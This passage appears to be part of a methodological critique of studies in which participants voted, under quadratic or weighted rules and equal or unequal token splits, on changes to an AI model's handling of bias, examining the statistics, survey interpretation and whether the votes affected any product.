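| Blind, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

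Tracking preferences was the most popular option in all four Global South groups. The voting rule mainly affected support for using additional information about the user, which averaged 27% under weighted voting and 15% under quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues tested all four shares together and found a p-value of 0.022, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the voting rule made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 2% of the time.

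The p-value rises to 0.107 in an analysis that allows the rule's effect to depend on the token distribution. Because of how the team coded the groups, this p-value applies only to the rule's effect among people in the 20/80 groups, who were about half the sample. There was no sign that the rule worked differently under the two distributions (p = 0.93), so the earlier p-value is more informative.

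A bigger problem is that people discussed the proposal in a forum with their own group before voting. The test treats their votes as independent, but one persuasive comment about privacy could have turned a whole group against giving the model more information. Voters had no reason under the square-root formula to avoid that option in particular, and the team doesn't explain why support for it fell.

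The shares also don't add up to 100%. In the Global South round, about 13% of the tokens are missing under quadratic voting and 7% under weighted voting. Some people may not have voted, but Sharma and colleagues don't discuss the gap. The missing tokens don't explain the result, since rescaling the shares to 100% still leaves the option with about 18% under quadratic voting and 29% under weighted voting.

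Among blind participants, the voting rule had no significant effect (p = 0.37). Flags or tags led in three of the groups, while tracking preferences led under weighted voting with 20/80 tokens. The team calls the effect of token distribution in this round significant, but the p-value was 0.08, and that result covers only the 36 people who used weighted voting. The simpler analysis of all 75 people gave a p-value of 0.41.

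### Average shares and winning options

An option can have the highest average share and still lose the vote. Suppose 25 people vote under the weighted rule, and five of them hold 80% of the tokens. If those five put everything on flags and the other twenty put everything on tracking, tracking has an average share of 80%, but flags win with 80% of the tokens. Under quadratic voting, taking square roots can also change the options' order. Average shares reliably show the winner only in groups with weighted voting and equal tokens. Tracking therefore won in that group in the Global South round, and flags won in the corresponding group of blind participants.

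Sharma and colleagues wrote in their interim report that different voting configurations led to different winners. The report's table of average shares covers only the Global South round, in which the same option led in every group. The claim may still be true of the final tallies or of the blind participants. But different people voted in each group, so a different winner could reflect their opinions instead of the voting rule. Counting each group's ballots under both rules would have shown how often the rule alone changed the result.

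The debate study produced a steadier pattern:

| Group | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | Feedback loop | Analyze emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

The option of more specific facts led in every group, though by only two points under quadratic voting with 20/80 tokens. Sharma and colleagues observe that the gap between analyzing emotion and adding a feedback loop was narrower in the 20/80 groups, and attribute this to the influence of the people who held most of the tokens. But each person counts equally in these averages however many tokens they hold, so the extra tokens gave nobody more influence over the figures.

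Republicans supported adding facts less than Democrats did (p = 0.084) and supported the feedback loop more (p = 0.054). Neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only about 25 participants were Republicans. The paper's discussion section still cites these differences as an example of how party affiliation shapes people's views of AI output.

### How people rated the process

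Participants in the nurse study generally liked the experience. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 6.23 for the statement that it was enjoyable or meaningful, and 5.80 for the statement that they would trust the process to determine what counts as stereotypical bias. The percentages reported for the first statement are consistent with 138 respondents, so almost 40 of the 177 participants apparently did not answer. If people who disliked the process were more likely to skip the question, the average is too high.

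To find out how democratic the process felt, the team adapted questions from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates how democratic countries are. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the team estimated how much the voting rule and the token distribution changed their ratings. These are the main differences that Sharma and colleagues report for the nurse study:

| Comparison | Measure | Difference in points | p-value |
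|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic instead of weighted | Fairness of the voting method | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Quadratic instead of weighted | Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Quadratic instead of weighted | Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Quadratic instead of weighted | Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Quadratic instead of weighted | Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |
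| Quadratic instead of weighted | Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Equal instead of 20/80 | Tokens could cause unexpected outcomes | −0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Equal instead of 20/80 | Electoral democracy | +0.28 | 0.001 |

People found quadratic voting fairer than weighted voting but rated it lower on several measures of democracy. The team mentions the lower ratings in its results, but its discussion emphasizes the favorable ones.

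Distributing tokens equally had the clearest effect. People in the 20/80 groups were much more likely than those with equal tokens to think that the distribution could lead to unexpected outcomes. Equal tokens also improved ratings of electoral democracy, which makes sense because those questions asked whether the vote was free and fair and whether everyone had the right to vote.

The team prefers quadratic voting with equal tokens. Its main evidence is an interaction, the effect of combining the two beyond what each contributes separately. The interaction was 0.62 points for whether the voting method was a meaningful way for people to include their voice (p = 0.003) and 0.60 for deliberative democracy (p = 0.033). But a positive interaction does not by itself show that the combination is best. For example, if quadratic voting lowered ratings by 0.6 points when tokens were unequal, an interaction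 of 0.6 would only cancel that loss when tokens were equal.

The ratings in the debate study don't support combining quadratic voting with equal tokens either. Sharma and colleagues report that this preferred design had the lowest average rating for the voting process, at 3.89, compared with 3.93 for weighted voting with 20/80, 3.96 for weighted with equal tokens and 4.17 for quadratic with 20/80, though the differences are small. One participant liked the square root because it reduced the advantage of people with more tokens, which may help explain why quadratic voting did well in the unequal group.

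Equal tokens raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points in the debate study (p < 0.001). The 2024 version of the paper also reports that quadratic voting improved perceptions of liberal democracy, but the nurse study suggests the opposite.

Participants' comments suggest that many did not distinguish the voting rule from the token distribution. One person in the nurse study praised quadratic voting because "no one had special influence", but that came from giving everyone equal tokens. Others liked being able to divide their votes among several options, which both rules allowed, so much of the approval was probably for vote splitting itself.

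### Problems with the ratings

Some of the team's conclusions contradict the reported coefficients. In the nurse study, the coefficients for whether the process was "good at maintaining order" are −0.33 for quadratic voting and −0.31 for equal tokens. A negative coefficient ordinarily means a lower rating, but Sharma and colleagues conclude that people rated order higher in both cases. They interpret the negative coefficient for unexpected outcomes as a lower rating.

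The decisiveness result is more confusing because the team interprets a high score in two contradictory ways. Equal tokens have a coefficient of −0.43, which the team takes to mean that people found the process more decisive. That would be right if participants had rated the statement that the process was "indecisive", as in the debate study's survey. But the interim report on the nurse study words it as "decisive", and the team cites an average of 4.12 out of 5 as evidence that people in the equal groups found the process decisive.

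The debate study has a similar problem. The team says quadratic voting and equal tokens reduced concerns about unexpected outcomes, but the coefficients it cites, 0.48 and 0.40, are positive. If these refer to the survey statement that the token distribution could have unexpected results, concern increased. The team may have reversed some of the scores without saying so, or misread them. It has posted data from the nurse study online, so other researchers may be able to settle the question for that study.

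The nurse study had 23 measures of how people saw the process, and the team could test the effects of the voting rule, the distribution of voting power and their interaction on each. If nothing had any effect, three or four of these 69 possible tests would still give p-values below 0.05 by chance. The team reports about ten such results, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but those with p-values around 0.04 are weak evidence. The article does not mention any correction for multiple tests.

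Many of the V-Dem questions suit a country better than a one-hour session. In the debate study, one political equality statement was that "wealthy individuals do not have more political influence than ordinary citizens". The token distribution strongly affected participants' answers, so they may have applied this statement to the vote instead of to society. One liberal democracy statement was that AI models would operate without interference from their development team. Someone who wanted developers to stay in control of their models could reject that statement without finding the vote any less democratic.

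For other questions, people had to predict whether developers would be accountable for flaws or put users' interests first, but taking part in the session gave them little basis for an answer. The high V-Dem scores show only that participants felt the voting process was democratic, though the team concludes from them that it "is democratic". The group with quadratic voting and a 20/80 token split gave the process its highest average rating in the debate study, yet few people would consider that split democratic in an ordinary election.

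The size of the nurse study is also uncertain. The interim report lists 183 participants, including 81 blind people, while the 2026 article lists 177, including 75 blind people. The article doesn't explain why its count is six lower. The University of Illinois project page gives 235, which doesn't match either total even with the 56 pilot participants added. Most of the article's survey averages and coefficients are identical to those in the interim report, so the team may have analyzed the same people both times. The demographic percentages in both documents fit a total of 184.

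### Comparisons the team did not make

The studies compared four versions of the same process. They had no group with one vote per person, no group that only answered a survey, and no group that learned of a decision made by a company. Because nobody in the experiments experienced a centralized decision, they cannot support the statement by Sharma and colleagues in the 2026 article that their results indicate a DAO-based process can increase satisfaction and equity compared with decisions by a small group such as an AI company.

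High ratings don't establish that the vote itself made participants satisfied. They received $40 for an hour of discussing AI and might have enjoyed a focus group or a survey just as much. The team also told them at the start why their involvement mattered, which may have encouraged favorable answers. A fair comparison would give another group the same payment, introduction and discussion, then let the company choose an option and explain its choice. If that group were just as satisfied, the vote would have added little to how people felt, though it might still have led to a better decision.

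The team plans to make some of these comparisons, testing its process against top-down moderation, crowd voting without discussion, and expert-only audits. It wants to measure trust, transparency and how well each method corrects errors. The comparison with crowd voting would be especially useful because it could show whether the forum and the chatbot contribute anything that a quick poll would not.

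### Whether the votes changed a model

In the nurse study, 81% of those who answered agreed or strongly agreed that the final design of the model would use their input appropriately. But one blind participant thought developers might put commercial needs or deadlines first, or decide that meeting disabled people's needs was too much work. In the debate study, some people were unsure how far companies would carry out the decisions or keep the public informed. Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and later audits to check that developers comply.

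The doubters had good reason, since OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding. The team's publications report no changes to DALL·E or ChatGPT as a result of the votes. One sentence in the 2026 article seems to say that the study trained a language model on participants' preferences, but the methods section describes no such step. That sentence cites other researchers' work on training models to find agreement among people, so it probably describes that work instead.

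The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues in *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short* that the teams funded by OpenAI's grant program had a purely advisory role. It says their experiments remained disconnected from OpenAI's decisions about releasing products, and that the program looked more like market research than democracy. This fairly describes who held the power, though advice can influence a company without leaving a public record.

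OpenAI would have had trouble following the votes even if it had wanted to, because the nurse study produced eight separate results and the team had set no rule for combining them into one decision. On average, tracking preferences came out ahead in five groups, and flags or tags came out ahead in three.
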